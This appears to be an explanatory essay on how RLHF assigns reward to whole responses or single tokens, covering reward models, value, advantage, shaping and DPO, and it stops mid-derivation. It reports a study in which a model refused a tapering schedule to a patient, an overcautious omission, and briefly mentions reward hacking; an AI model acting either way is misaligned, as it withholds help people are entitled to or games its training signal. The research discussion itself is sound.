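# Scoring helpfulness and harmlessness: whole responses or single tokens

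## How a response gets its score

A large language model is a program that writes text by predicting what comes next. Developers first train it on many documents, then train it again to answer questions well and avoid causing harm. In the second round, the model writes responses, a person or another program scores them, and a learning algorithm adjusts the model to make high-scoring responses more likely. Developers want the scores to capture helpfulness (how well a response serves the person who asked) and harmlessness (whether it avoids hurting that person or anyone else). *A Survey on Progress in LLM Alignment* (Ji, Wu and colleagues, 2025) lists both, together with honesty, as aims of alignment, the effort to make models behave as people intend.

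There are two opposed views about how much text a score should cover. On one view, only a finished response can be helpful or harmless, so a score for anything smaller has no meaning of its own. On the other, scores for sentences or even single words are enough, and they give the learning algorithm more information. Some of this disagreement is substantive, but some arises because "token-level reward" can refer to several different things.

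### Writing one token at a time

A token is a word or a piece of a word. The prompt and whatever the model has written so far make up the prefix. From the prefix the model computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary. The software then draws one token, adds it to the prefix and runs the model again, until it draws a marker that ends the response. The probability of a whole response $y$ to a prompt $x$ is therefore a product:

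$$\pi(y \mid x) = \prod_{t=1}^{T} \pi(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})$$

Here $y_t$ is the token at position $t$, $y_{<t}$ is the tokens before it, and $T$ is the number of tokens. In reinforcement learning (learning from rewards instead of from correct examples), the policy $\pi$ is a rule that gives each possible action a probability. *A First-Principles Derivation of LLM Policy Optimization* (Shen, Luo and colleagues, 2026) shows that text generation fits the standard theory exactly, with the prefix as the state, the next token as the action, and the prefix plus that token as the next state.

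Token-level scoring fits the mathematics, but that does not make a token a unit of meaning. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) gives the example of "2024", which may take one to four tokens depending on how the software splits text. When a word spans several tokens, the first largely determines the rest.

### From comparisons to a reward model

A model trained only on documents tends to ramble. In *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Lambert (2026) prompted such a model, Llama 3.1 405B, with "The president of the united states in 2006 was". It gave the right name, then continued with text about the governor of Florida, an executive order and a calendar note about 2009. A model with further training answered in two sentences and stopped.

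Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) made this further training famous. OpenAI's InstructGPT set the pattern in 2022, with three steps. Developers first fine-tune the model on roughly 10,000 examples of good answers. They then collect human judgments. For InstructGPT, labellers ranked between four and nine responses to each of about 33,000 prompts, and every ranking breaks down into pairs with a winner and a loser. Finally, the model writes responses to about 31,000 more prompts, and the algorithm adjusts the model according to the scores those responses get. Current recipes have many more stages, and for mathematics or code an automatic checker often replaces the human judgments.

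Nobody can pay people to read every response that a model writes during training, so the judgments go into a reward model, a second network that predicts them. It is usually a copy of the language model with one small extra layer, which converts the network's internal state at the last token into a single number $r(x, y)$. Training rests on the Bradley–Terry model, an old statistical account of paired comparisons, in which the probability that a person prefers response $y_c$ (chosen) to $y_r$ (rejected) depends only on the gap between their scores:

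$$P(y_c \succ y_r \mid x) = \sigma\big(r(x,y_c) - r(x,y_r)\big), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}$$

The loss, the quantity that training makes small, is the negative logarithm of this probability:

$$\mathcal{L} = -\log \sigma\big(r(x,y_c) - r(x,y_r)\big)$$

If the chosen response scores 2.0 and the rejected one 0.5, the model assigns a probability of 0.82 to the human's choice, and the loss is 0.20. If the scores are reversed, the loss is 1.70, and training raises the chosen response's score relative to the rejected one's. Adding the same constant to every score changes neither the probability nor the loss.

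The loss does not show which part of a response made it win or lose. A labeller who rejects an answer for one dangerous sentence produces the same kind of label as a labeller who dislikes its tone. The reward model may learn to tell these cases apart over many comparisons, but a single comparison does not distinguish them. Direct preference optimization, a later method that skips the separate reward model, uses the same kind of comparisons.

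### The drift penalty and where the reward lands

A reward model is only a stand-in for human judgment. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) gives the standard reason for not maximizing its score alone: the policy may exploit its errors. RLHF therefore subtracts a penalty for drifting away from a frozen copy of the starting model, the reference policy $\pi_{\text{ref}}$:

$$\max_{\pi}\; \mathbb{E}\big[\,r(x,y)\,\big] - \beta\, \mathrm{KL}\big(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}}\big)$$

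KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how much one probability distribution differs from another, and $\beta$ sets the strength of the penalty for drift. Lambert notes that many developers who train models on checkable reasoning problems have dropped this penalty, but it remains part of the classic set-up.

The two terms differ in kind. The reward model's score belongs to the complete response. The drift, as *KL-Regularised Q-Learning* (2025) sets out, splits exactly into a sum of expected per-token terms, because the probability of a response is a product over its tokens. Implementations use this. Let $p_t$ be the probability that the policy gives to the token at position $t$ after the text before it, and let $p^{\text{ref}}_t$ be the probability that the reference policy gives to the same token. In the version that Shen and colleagues write out, the reward at position $t$ is

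$$r_t = -\beta \log \frac{p_t}{p^{\text{ref}}_t} \;+\; \begin{cases} r(x,y) & \text{if } t = T \\ 0 & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

so that every token carries its own drift penalty and the last one also carries the entire score.

Suppose a user asks, "Can I mix bleach and ammonia to clean the bath?" and the model responds, "No. The fumes are toxic." The response has eight tokens, counting each word, each full stop and the end marker. Suppose also that the reward model's score is 2.0, $\beta$ is 0.1, and the policy gives "No" a probability of 0.6 where the reference policy gave it 0.3. The two policies give every other token the same probability. Then "No" receives −0.1 × log 2, or about −0.07, the next six tokens receive 0, and the end marker, which the user never sees, receives 2.0.

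### Value and advantage

The algorithm evaluates each token by its effect on the expected final score, not by that token's own reward. The value of a prefix is the final score the policy would get, on average, if it continued writing from there. The advantage of a token is how much it raises or lowers the expected score compared with the policy's average choice at that point.

Suppose 60 per cent of responses in the example start with "No" and average 1.5, while the rest average −1.0. The value of the prompt alone is then 0.6 × 1.5 − 0.4 × 1.0 = 0.5, and the advantage of "No" is 1.5 − 0.5 = 1.0. The table continues the calculation with invented values for the later prefixes, and its last three columns leave out drift.

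| Token | Reward placed on it | Value after it | Advantage | Shared advantage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No | −0.07 | 1.5 | +1.0 | +1.5 |
| . | 0 | 1.8 | +0.3 | +1.5 |
| The | 0 | 1.8 | 0 | +1.5 |
| fumes | 0 | 1.9 | +0.1 | +1.5 |
| are | 0 | 1.9 | 0 | +1.5 |
| toxic | 0 | 2.0 | +0.1 | +1.5 |
| . | 0 | 2.0 | 0 | +1.5 |
| end marker | 2.0 | (finished) | 0 | +1.5 |

The end marker receives the whole score but has no advantage, because the outcome was already certain by then. "No" has the highest advantage, even though its reward is the lowest. The first full stop also has a positive advantage, because it rules out "No problem, go ahead".

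Nobody knows the true values, so an algorithm has to estimate them. Proximal policy optimization (PPO), the algorithm behind early RLHF, does this by training a second network, called a value model, which according to Shen and colleagues roughly doubles the memory and computation. Group relative policy optimization (GRPO) does without a value model. It samples several responses to the same prompt, subtracts the group's average score from each response's score, divides by the spread of the group's scores, and gives the result to every token in the response. The last column shows this for a group average of 0.5, before the division, with "The" getting as much credit as "No".

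### What is judged, what is rewarded, what counts as an action

The example involves three choices of unit, which writers often confuse. The first is the unit that people judge, which here was the whole response, though they could have marked each of the two sentences instead. The second is the unit that receives the reward, which is the last token in the classic set-up. The third is the unit that the update treats as one action. PPO and its relatives compare an action's probability under the current policy with its probability under the slightly older version that generated the text, and they stop rewarding further movement once that ratio has shifted too far. "No. The fumes are toxic." has eight such ratios if each token is an action, but only one if the whole response is.

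These choices need not match. *S2T-RLHF* (2026) starts from a reward for the whole response, divides it among the sentences and then divides each sentence's share among its tokens. The term "token-level reward" correctly describes where this reward is placed, but it misleadingly suggests that each token was judged. GRPO judges each response once and gives all its tokens the same advantage, but it computes a separate probability ratio for every token. Zheng, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Group Sequence Policy Optimization*, blame that mismatch for unstable training and argue that "the unit of optimization objective should match the unit of reward". They instead treat the whole response as one action. Their argument is about the update and does not settle whether helpfulness can be judged in smaller pieces.

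### Three meanings of "token-level"

A token's score also depends on how much of the surrounding text the scoring method uses. The crudest method scores each token in isolation, as a list of forbidden words does, so "toxic" gets the same score in a warning as in an insult. Adding up these scores gives an additive score for the response, in which no part affects another part's contribution.

A score can instead depend on the prefix, as values, advantages and any score from a network that reads from left to right do. After the bleach question, "No" is a promising start, but the response could still continue as "No problem", so a prefix-based score has to average over possible continuations.

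A method can wait until the response is complete and then score each token in light of the whole. *Each Reward to Its Relevant Tokens* (2026) applies this to training with several rewards at once. In one of its examples, a model writes a database query in which only the selected column is wrong, yet a shared advantage credits the entire query, including the wrong column. Its method runs the finished response through the model twice, with and without the information a given reward depends on, and places most of that reward's advantage on the tokens whose predicted probabilities change.

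An argument against scoring tokens in isolation therefore does not apply to the other two kinds of score. Hardly anyone seems to defend isolated token scores as a full measure of helpfulness. The serious disagreement is about whether scores that use context add anything to the whole-response judgment from which many of them derive.

### Outcome and process reward models

Research on mathematical reasoning makes a similar distinction between outcome reward models (ORMs) and process reward models (PRMs). An ORM learns from one label per response, typically whether the final answer is correct, and gives the whole response one score. A PRM learns from labels on individual steps and scores each step, and a rule such as taking the average or the minimum combines the step scores into a total. If a solution contains two errors that cancel out, its outcome label is "correct", but two of its step labels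 should be "incorrect".

The distinction lies more in the labels than in how the model is built. Lambert explains that many ORMs produce a number at every token because their developers copy the outcome label onto each token during training and pool the predictions afterwards. That makes an ORM look much like a value model, but an ORM learns from a fixed set of labelled solutions, while a value model learns from the current policy's responses and has to change as the policy changes.

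Step labels for PRMs can mean two different things. *Enhancing Large Language Model Reasoning with Reward Models* (Liu, Xu and colleagues, 2025) separates labels that record whether a step is correct in itself from labels that estimate how likely the step is to lead to a right answer. A correct but useless step scores well on the first kind and may score badly on the second. Only the first kind is a strictly local judgment, because the second is a forecast about the whole response.

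### Why the unit matters

Human feedback is scarce and expensive, as Ji and colleagues stress, and a comparison of two whole responses is about the least expensive kind to collect. Labeling individual steps takes more work and requires deciding what counts as a step. With whole-response scores, the learning algorithm has to work out which parts of the text earned the score. Researchers call this credit assignment, and *Towards better dense rewards in Reinforcement Learning Applications* (2025) traces much of its difficulty to placing the score on the final token alone.

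The difficulty grows as responses get longer. Zhang (2026), in *From Reasoning to Agentic*, puts a typical response in early RLHF at about 500 tokens. DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model, averages around 23,000 on problems from a hard mathematics competition, and agents that use tools over many turns often exceed 100,000. Giving every token the same advantage is crude but workable for short responses. But in a long agent run, a wrong tool call at the third turn gets the same penalty as each of the dozens of correct actions after it.

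Both whole-response and local scores can fail on safety. If an otherwise excellent answer contains one dangerous instruction and still scores above average, an advantage shared by all its tokens makes that instruction more likely along with the rest. Local scores could single out the instruction, but they could also penalize the word "ammonia" in a warning about ammonia, or miss a series of harmless-looking steps that add up to something harmful. Any score, whether it covers one token or the whole response, can lead to reward hacking, in which the policy raises the score without improving what it was meant to measure. Which of these failures is worse depends on whether the harm can be traced to particular parts of the response.

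## The argument that helpfulness and harmlessness belong to the whole response

Several papers assume that only a complete response has a score. *Back to Basics* (Ahmadian, Cremer and colleagues, 2024) argues for a simpler training algorithm than PPO because human-preference training offers "no true rewards for any intermediary tokens in the generation". *Direction-Aware Token Credit Assignment with Reward-Model Gradients* (Hu, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) says that preference training "relies on evaluating complete responses", because judging whether a response is useful often takes context. On the safety side, *BeaverTails* (Ji, Liu and colleagues, 2023), a dataset of over 330,000 labelled question-answer pairs, treats each pair "as a whole, rather than scoring the toxicity of individual utterances".

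These statements differ in strength. Ahmadian's is mainly about data: nobody collected scores for tokens, so there are none to use. Hu's is about how people judge usefulness, and it does not stop the same paper from spreading a response's score over its tokens. Only the one in *BeaverTails* is about what makes a text harmful. A fair reconstruction of the argument behind all three runs as follows:

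1. A response is helpful or harmful because of its effect on people.
2. The effect of any one sentence depends on the other sentences, on what the response leaves out and on what the person asked.
3. A sentence or token therefore has no fixed amount of helpfulness or harmlessness of its own.
4. So only the complete response has a score in its own right, and any score for a part must derive from that one.

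Few people would dispute the first step, and there is good evidence for the second. The weak point is the move from the third step to the fourth, because a part without a fixed score could still have a score that depends on its context.

### Sentences that change each other

Suppose a response begins "Take ibuprofen for the pain" and ends "but not if you have a stomach ulcer". For a reader with an ulcer, the beginning would be dangerous without the ending. Contradictions also depend on more than one sentence, since two sentences can each be reasonable and still be incompatible. The rating guide for *HelpSteer2* (2024), a dataset for training reward models, has raters judge whether a response is consistent with itself and whether a reader can follow its logic, which they can't do from a single sentence. Even *S2T-RLHF*, which divides a response's reward among its sentences, accepts that they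 play complementary roles and warns that an uneven division can suppress sentences the answer needs.

For example, a user might ask which of two equally good software libraries, A or B, to use. The first sentence of the response recommends A or B, and the second gives installation steps for A or B. The response scores 1 if both sentences are about the same library and 0 otherwise.

| | Steps for A | Steps for B |
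|---|---|---|
| Recommends A | 1 | 0 |
| Recommends B | 0 | 1 |

Now suppose that each sentence has a fixed score, $f$ for the recommendation and $g$ for the steps, and that the response's score is their sum, $R(i,j) = f(i) + g(j)$. The two matching responses together contain each of the four possible sentences once. So do the two mismatched ones. Their totals must therefore be equal:

$$R(A,A) + R(B,B) = f(A)+g(A)+f(B)+g(B) = R(A,B) + R(B,A)$$

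With the table's values, the left side is 2 and the right side is 0, so no additive score can match the table. The closest additive score by least squares gives all four responses 0.5, so it does not distinguish a good answer from a useless one.

Fixed sentence scores cannot rank the responses correctly. Ranking A followed by A above A followed by B requires the steps for A to score higher than the steps for B, but ranking B followed by B above B followed by A requires them to score lower. Labellers usually report only which response they prefer, and an additive reward model would fail to fit even those comparisons.

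The same calculation works as a general test. Take two versions of one part and two versions of another, and compute

$$I = R(A,A) - R(A,B) - R(B,A) + R(B,B)$$

A score is additive only if $I$ is 0 for every such swap. For the libraries, $I$ is 2, the largest value possible when scores run from 0 to 1. If the score counted sentences without spelling mistakes, $I$ would always be 0.

### How far the example reaches

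Reinforcement learning has a version of this result. In *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward*, Abel, Dabney and colleagues (2021) studied rewards that depend on the current state and action but not on the history. In one example, a designer wants an agent with two actions to choose a different one in each of two states. Any reward that makes both ways of doing this optimal also makes it optimal to choose the same action in both states, whichever action that is. Another example is closer to the libraries. If the state is only a position on a grid, no such reward can single out the behaviour "always move in the same direction", where any direction will do. They also drew tasks at random for small simulated environments, and in nearly every setting such rewards could not express some of the tasks, so the problem is not limited to contrived cases.

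*Settling the Reward Hypothesis* (2022) sets out the conditions under which preferences fit a plain sum of rewards. One statement of these conditions includes an axiom called Additivity, which implies that a preference between two continuations must not depend on what came before. The library user's preferences violate this axiom, because the user prefers the steps for A after a recommendation of A and the steps for B after a recommendation of B.

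Sentence scores can match the table if the state records the earlier choice, as it does in a language model, where the state is the prefix. The first sentence then scores 0 whichever library it recommends, and the second scores 1 if it matches the first and 0 otherwise. Any whole-response score can be rewritten in a similar way. In a long answer, a labeller could even score the second sentence by checking it against the first, without reading on. The example therefore rules out scoring sentences in isolation but not scoring them given the prefix, so it supports the third step of the argument but not the fourth.

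Research on simulated agents and robots has moved the same way. According to *Preference Transformer* (2023), earlier work commonly assumed that people judge an agent's behaviour by adding up equally weighted rewards that ignore history. *Non-Markovian Reward Modelling from Trajectory Labels via Interpretable Multiple Instance Learning* (Early, Bewley and colleagues, 2022) dropped the assumption that people assess each step independently. *Preference Transformer* replaced the plain sum with a weighted sum of history-dependent rewards, and used it to train agents on navigation and robotic tasks from real human preferences. Both methods still score individual steps, but they let those scores depend on context.

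Prefix-based scores still cannot account for the text that comes next. A scorer can either average over possible continuations of the ibuprofen advice or withhold judgment and credit the warning when it appears.

### What a response leaves out

An omission has no location in the text. Annotators for *SiniticMTError* (2025), a dataset of machine translation errors covering Chinese languages, highlight the words where each error occurs. When the translation leaves something out, there are no words to highlight, so under the guidelines, they insert the missing text and then highlight it.

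In medical advice, omissions appear to be the main danger. Wu, Nateghi Haredasht and colleagues (2025), in *First, do NOHARM*, tested 20 language models and four clinical search tools on cases that doctors had sent to specialists for advice. Depending on the system, following the recommendations could have caused severe harm in 2.9 to 24.6 per cent of cases, and omissions made up more than 80 per cent of the severe errors. Doing nothing carried a risk of severe harm in 37 per cent of cases, although a blank response contains no harmful token.

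*IatroBench* (Gringras, 2026) describes a patient taking a high dose of alprazolam, a sedative that can cause seizures if stopped suddenly. The patient has ten days of pills left and no doctor willing to prescribe more, and asks how to reduce the dose safely. In all five graded responses, Claude Opus warned about the danger and suggested ways to get a temporary prescription, but refused to give a schedule for reducing the dose. When a psychiatrist asked about the same case, all five responses included a schedule. On a scale of omission harm from 0 to 4, the responses to the patient averaged 2.0 and those to the psychiatrist 0.2. A reviewer checking each sentence for dangerous content would find little to object to in the responses to the patient.

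These scores need some caution. Gringras chose cases where safety training was likely to conflict with good medicine, and Claude Opus also graded the responses. A second grader, Gemini 3 Flash, found no omission harm in 87 per cent of the responses where the first had found some. Two physicians who used the second grader's rubric agreed with it about as well as they agreed with each other, or better, so Gringras blamed the rubric. Both graders saw the complete response, so seeing the whole text is evidently not enough to catch an omission, and a grader also needs a clear standard for what the response should include.

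Such a standard can be quite detailed. Gringras listed six to eight critical actions for each case, and the specialists in *First, do NOHARM* rated 4,249 possible actions across their cases. Completeness can therefore be divided into parts, but these are parts of an ideal answer, not passages in the actual response. Wu and colleagues express this as the difference between precision, which falls when a response recommends something inappropriate, and recall, which falls when it misses something necessary. A reader can mark a precision error in the response itself, but can mark a recall error only on the checklist.

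Some omissions do have an approximate location in the response. *LLMs as Span Annotators* (2025) uses the label "misleading" for a statement that is technically true but leaves out important information, which ties the omission to the statement it distorts. An omission also becomes final when the model produces the end marker. A prefix-based score could penalize that token for coming too soon, but the penalty would not show what was missing or where it belonged.

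Whether any of this applies to harmlessness depends on how one defines harm. *A General Language Assistant as a Laboratory for Alignment* (2021) points out that if being harmed is never in a person's interest, and failing to act in their interest always harms them, then helpfulness and harmlessness reduce to a single criterion. On that definition, harmlessness is just as hard to trace to particular tokens as helpfulness. If harm includes only what a response actively does, much more of it can be traced this way.

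### The same words for a different request

The same text can be harmful in response to one request and helpful in response to another. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022), the InstructGPT paper, gives the example of toxic text, which could do harm if it came from a public chatbot but could be useful to someone building a toxicity detector. Its labellers originally marked outputs as "potentially harmful", but the researchers dropped the question because it took too much guesswork about how people would use the text. They replaced it with narrower questions about properties that are easier to identify, such as whether an output contains violent content or denigrates a protected group.

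*BeaverTails* labels each question and answer as a pair. Annotators mark a pair as safe only if it poses no risk in any of 14 categories of harm, but a pair with a dangerous question can still be safe if the answer is good. The dataset ranks helpfulness separately from harmlessness, so accurate instructions for making methamphetamine would count as both helpful, because they do what the user asked, and extremely harmful.

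Helpfulness and harmlessness depend on the request, so a score has to take the request into account. This is a weaker reason to score whole responses than it seems, because a model that scores single tokens can take the prompt as input, just as a reward model for whole responses does. A list of forbidden words fails because it ignores the request, and it would fail just as badly if it gave one score to the entire response.

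### What developers ask people to judge

Developers mostly ask people to judge complete responses. In *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2022), Anthropic's researchers showed crowdworkers two responses at each turn of a conversation. The workers picked the more helpful and honest one or, when they were trying to provoke bad behaviour, the more harmful one. The researchers largely let the workers decide what these words meant, because they expected human feedback to be most valuable for intuitions that are "easy to elicit but difficult to formalize and automate". InstructGPT's labellers likewise rated the overall quality of each output from 1 to 7.

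This is why Ahmadian and colleagues find no true rewards for tokens, but it results from a choice about what data to collect. In *Fine-Grained Human Feedback Gives Better Rewards for Language Model Training* (2023), Wu, Hu and colleagues had workers mark errors inside responses. Missing information was the only kind of error they had to mark on the whole text. The workers agreed more often about these errors than about which of two responses was better.

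Whole-response preferences are not an especially reliable standard either. Annotators for *BeaverTails* agreed on about 62 per cent of helpfulness comparisons and 61 per cent of harmlessness comparisons, when random choices would agree about half the time if there were no ties. They agreed 82 per cent of the time on whether a question-answer pair was safe. Annotators judged the complete text in both tasks, so the unit being scored can't explain the difference. They probably agreed more often on safety because a yes-or-no question with listed categories is easier than a ranking.

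Better evidence comes from how people judge fragments. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) draws on a finding that when people compared short segments of an agent's behaviour, regret predicted their choices better than the total reward within each segment. Regret is how far the agent fell short of the best it could have done. People apparently judged a fragment by what it meant for the rest of the task. The paper therefore bases its simulated human feedback on complete runs, even though this makes credit assignment harder.

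### Properties with and without a location

The argument's strength depends on the property being scored. "Helpful" and "harmless" each cover many properties, and some of these depend almost entirely on a small part of the response.

| Property | Text needed to judge it | What could change the judgment |
|---|---|---|
| A slur | One word | Whether the response uses the word or quotes it |
| A leaked phone number | The digits | Whether the number is already public |
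| A false statement | One sentence | A correction later on |
| Inconsistency | Two sentences, perhaps far apart | A sentence that reconciles them |
| Tone | Most of the response | A change of manner over several sentences |
| Completeness | The whole response and the request | Any sentence that supplies what was missing |

The phone number is the clearest local case, because nothing the model writes afterwards can undo the leak. A false statement is slightly less local, since correcting it soon afterwards may remove most of the damage. Tone is the least local, because twenty curt sentences make an answer rude though none of them is rude enough to single out. A single curt sentence in a friendly answer may go unnoticed.

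Even purely local properties can fail the additivity test. Suppose a two-sentence response counts as harmless only if both sentences are harmless. It scores 1 when both are and 0 in the other three cases, so $I$ is 1 and no sum of fixed scores reproduces the results. A judge could still mark each sentence separately and take the lower mark, much as some process reward models take the minimum of their step scores. The separate marks contain all the information needed, but adding them is the wrong way to combine them. The libraries are a harder case, because a judge who sees one sentence alone learns nothing about whether the response is good.

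The text being judged therefore has to include all the parts that interact. A sentence may be enough to judge a slur. Judging an inconsistency requires at least the two passages that conflict, which could be a small fraction of a long response. Judging completeness requires the whole response and often material outside it.

### Conversations and agent runs

Just as a sentence's value depends on the sentences around it, a response's value depends on the rest of the conversation. A clarifying question such as "Is this for work or for a personal project?" doesn't immediately help the user, and a labeller comparing single responses might well prefer a confident guess. *CollabLLM* (2025) attributes models' passivity, such as guessing instead of asking, to rewards for the next turn. Its method simulates how the conversation could continue after each response and rewards the response for its estimated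 long-term contribution. In a study with 201 people, the resulting model raised user satisfaction by 17.6 per cent and cut the time users spent by 10.4 per cent.

When a conversation is scored as a whole, credit has to be divided among its responses, just as a response's score has to be divided among its tokens. *Implicit Turn-Wise Policy Optimization for Proactive User-LLM Interaction* (2026) gives rewards to individual turns. In the mathematics tutoring session it examines in detail, the first response had the highest reward from the twentieth training step onwards, which is consistent with the value of clearing up an ambiguity early. Rewards for single tokens were much less stable from one training step to another. One session is weak evidence, but it suggests that a turn can be a sensible unit of credit even when only the conversation as a whole succeeds or fails.

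Safety can also depend on facts from outside the current exchange. In *Safe for Whom?* (2025), evaluators assessed the same health and financial advice with and without a profile of the user. Roy Chowdhury and Garimella (2026) made a similar comparison in *How Safe Is ChatGPT Health Advice?*, using 15,555 real health conversations from users in India, Nigeria, Brazil and Pakistan. They had a language model rate the responses once on the current conversation alone, and once with a summary of what the user had revealed in earlier conversations. About one in four conversations that looked safe the first time were rated unsafe the second time. Fitness advice went from one of the safest-looking categories to one of the riskiest, because exercise or fasting that suits a healthy adult can injure someone with an ulcer or a history of surgery. The ratings measure risk as a model perceives it, not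 actual injuries, but the shift is large enough to take seriously.

A judge doesn't have to score the entire history as one unit. Roy Chowdhury and Garimella gave the judge more context but still rated one response at a time, and took the lowest rating as the score for the conversation. Similarly, a judge can read a whole response and then mark one sentence.

The problem grows with agents that use tools. Deleting a folder is harmless if the agent copied its contents forty turns earlier but may be disastrous otherwise. The agent could end both runs with the same message, "I have tidied up the project". A run also has consequences after it ends, the same difficulty that led InstructGPT's researchers to give up on the label "potentially harmful". If we apply the argument consistently, we have to judge the whole conversation rather than the response, then the user's history or the agent's run,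 and eventually everything that happens as a result.

The reasons for scoring the response rather than a larger unit are practical. Once the response ends, a person can read it and act on it, and it is short enough for a labeller to compare with another. Larger units are also harder to learn from. Abel and colleagues doubt that rewards based on the full history are a reasonable target for learning, because the number of possible histories grows so quickly with their length.

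## How a whole-response score can be rewritten as token scores

A sentence with no fixed score can still have a score that depends on the text before it. The main reply to the argument for scoring whole responses is that such scores can be derived from the whole-response score. Each token's score is the change in value it causes, where value is the expected final score if the policy continues from that point. This method works for any whole-response score, including one for consistency or completeness.

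### Adding up changes in value

Let $V_t$ be the value after the first $t$ tokens of a response, so that $V_0$ is the value of the prompt alone. After the last token there are no continuations left to average over, and $V_T$ is simply the final score $r(x,y)$. The credit of token $t$ is

$$c_t = V_t - V_{t-1}$$

In the sum of these credits, every value between the first and the last appears once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign:

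$$\sum_{t=1}^{T} c_t = (V_1 - V_0) + (V_2 - V_1) + \dots + (V_T - V_{T-1}) = r(x,y) - V_0$$

Mathematicians call such a sum telescoping. In the bleach example, the advantages add up to 1.5, the final score of 2.0 minus the prompt's value of 0.5.

Without the drift penalty, the change in value equals the advantage for a language model, because adding a given token to a given prefix always produces the same new prefix. In a game with dice, the change in value would also include luck.

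All responses to a prompt share the same $V_0$, so subtracting it doesn't change their ranking. The credit of any span, such as a sentence, is the sum of its tokens' credits. In the sentence "I would use A", most of the credit probably goes to the token "A".

### The two libraries again

The library example from the previous section shows how this gets around the additivity test. In that example, a response scores 1 if its installation steps match the library it recommends and 0 otherwise. Suppose the policy opens with A half the time and with B half the time, and gives matching steps 90 per cent of the time after A but only 60 per cent of the time after B. The value is then 0.9 after A and 0.6 after B, and at the start it is 0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.6 = 0.75.

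Opening with A raises the value from 0.75 to 0.9 and scores +0.15. Matching steps then raise it to 1 and score +0.1, while mismatched steps drop it to 0 and score −0.9. Opening with B lowers the value from 0.75 to 0.6 and scores −0.15. Matching steps then score +0.4, and mismatched steps score −0.6. Both good responses total +0.25 and both bad ones total −0.75. These totals equal the original scores, 1 and 0, minus the starting value of 0.75.

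Unlike fixed sentence scores, these credits can do this, because the steps for A get +0.1 when they follow a recommendation of A and −0.6 when they follow a recommendation of B.

The credits also depend on the policy. The table compares the original policy with two others. One has learned to write the steps for B as reliably as those for A. The other, like the original, writes the steps for B less reliably, but it opens with A nine times out of ten.

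| | Original policy | Better at steps for B | Opens with A more often |
|---|---|---|---|
| Value of the prompt | 0.75 | 0.90 | 0.87 |
| Recommends A | +0.15 | 0 | +0.03 |
| then matching steps | +0.10 | +0.10 | +0.10 |
| then mismatched steps | −0.90 | −0.90 | −0.90 |
| Recommends B | −0.15 | 0 | −0.27 |
| then matching steps | +0.40 | +0.10 | +0.40 |
| then mismatched steps | −0.60 | −0.90 | −0.60 |
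| Score of a matching response | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Score of a mismatched response | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The same recommendation of B gets a credit of −0.15, 0 or −0.27, although the libraries are equally good and the user has no preference between them. The negative credit comes from the policy's tendency to get the steps for B wrong. That is useful for training, but it would be wrong as a measure of how helpful the sentence is. A person who read only the sentence would have no reason to mark it down.

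### Reward shaping

Researchers in reinforcement learning had studied this kind of rewriting long before large language models. Training is slow when the only reward comes at the end, so designers often add smaller rewards along the way, a practice called reward shaping. These added rewards can teach the wrong behaviour. Klassen (2016), in lecture slides, describes a 1998 experiment in which a simulated cyclist earned rewards for riding towards a goal but received no penalty for riding away from it. The cyclist learned to ride in circles around the starting point.

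Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, found a form of shaping that avoids the problem. The designer gives every state $s$ a number $\Phi(s)$, called its potential, and pays the agent the difference whenever it moves from one state to another. Without discounting of later rewards, the extra reward for moving from $s$ to $s'$ is

$$F(s, s') = \Phi(s') - \Phi(s)$$

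A cyclist who returns to the starting point gains no extra reward overall, because the potential there has not changed. The paper proves that extra rewards based on changes in potential never change which policies are optimal. It also proves that any other kind of extra reward can make a bad policy optimal in some environment, so a designer would need to know more about the environment to rule this out.

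Under any policy, the extra rewards lower the value of each state by that state's potential, provided that the potential is zero at the end. All the actions available in a state therefore lose the same amount of value, so their ranking does not change. Klassen notes that this preserves near-optimal policies as well as optimal ones. *RED* (2024), a paper on redistributing whole-response rewards, proves that advantages also stay the same.

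A language model can't return to an earlier state, since every token makes the prefix longer, but it can pad its response. If each cautious phrase earned a bonus of 0.1, the policy could raise its total by adding more of them. If the bonuses are instead changes in a potential, any gains along the way are subtracted by the end of the response.

The credits in the library example are a case of potential-based shaping. The whole score is first placed on the last token. The potential of each unfinished prefix is its value, and the potential of every finished response is zero. Each earlier token then gets a credit of $V_t - V_{t-1}$, and the last token gets $r(x,y) - V_{T-1}$.

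This rewriting preserves the gap in score between any two responses to the same prompt, and so the gap in expected score between any two policies. It doesn't preserve comparisons between prompts, so a perfect answer to an easy question might total +0.05 while a perfect answer to a hard one totals +0.9.

Shaping adds no information about what makes a response good. Wiewiora (2003), in *Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization are Equivalent*, proved a precise version of this for Q-learning, a standard algorithm that keeps a running estimate of each action's expected future reward. A learner with shaping rewards makes the same updates as a learner without them whose estimates start out higher by the potential. Shaping can therefore speed up learning or slow it down, depending on how good the potential is.

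### Direct preference optimization

The credits so far come from a known score and a known policy. Direct preference optimization (DPO) trains on comparisons between whole responses and produces token scores as a by-product.

DPO begins with the classic objective of a high score minus a penalty for drifting from the reference policy. The best policy for that objective has an exact formula:

$$\pi^*(y \mid x) = \frac{1}{Z(x)}\, \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\, e^{\,r(x,y)/\beta}$$

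It takes the reference policy's probability for each response, raises it if the score is high, and divides by $Z(x)$ so that the probabilities add up to 1. Solving for the score gives

$$r(x,y) = \beta \log \frac{\pi^*(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)} + \beta \log Z(x)$$

Nobody can compute $Z(x)$, because it is a sum over every possible response. But the Bradley–Terry model needs only the difference between two scores for the same prompt, and there $Z(x)$ cancels. DPO puts this expression into the reward model's loss and adjusts the policy directly:

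$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}} = -\log \sigma\left( \beta \log \frac{\pi(y_c \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_c \mid x)} - \beta \log \frac{\pi(y_r \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_r \mid x)} \right)$$

The policy thus acts as its own reward model. A response has a high implied score if the trained policy is much more likely to write it than the reference policy is.

The probability of a response is a product over its tokens, so the logarithm turns the implied score into a sum with one term per token:

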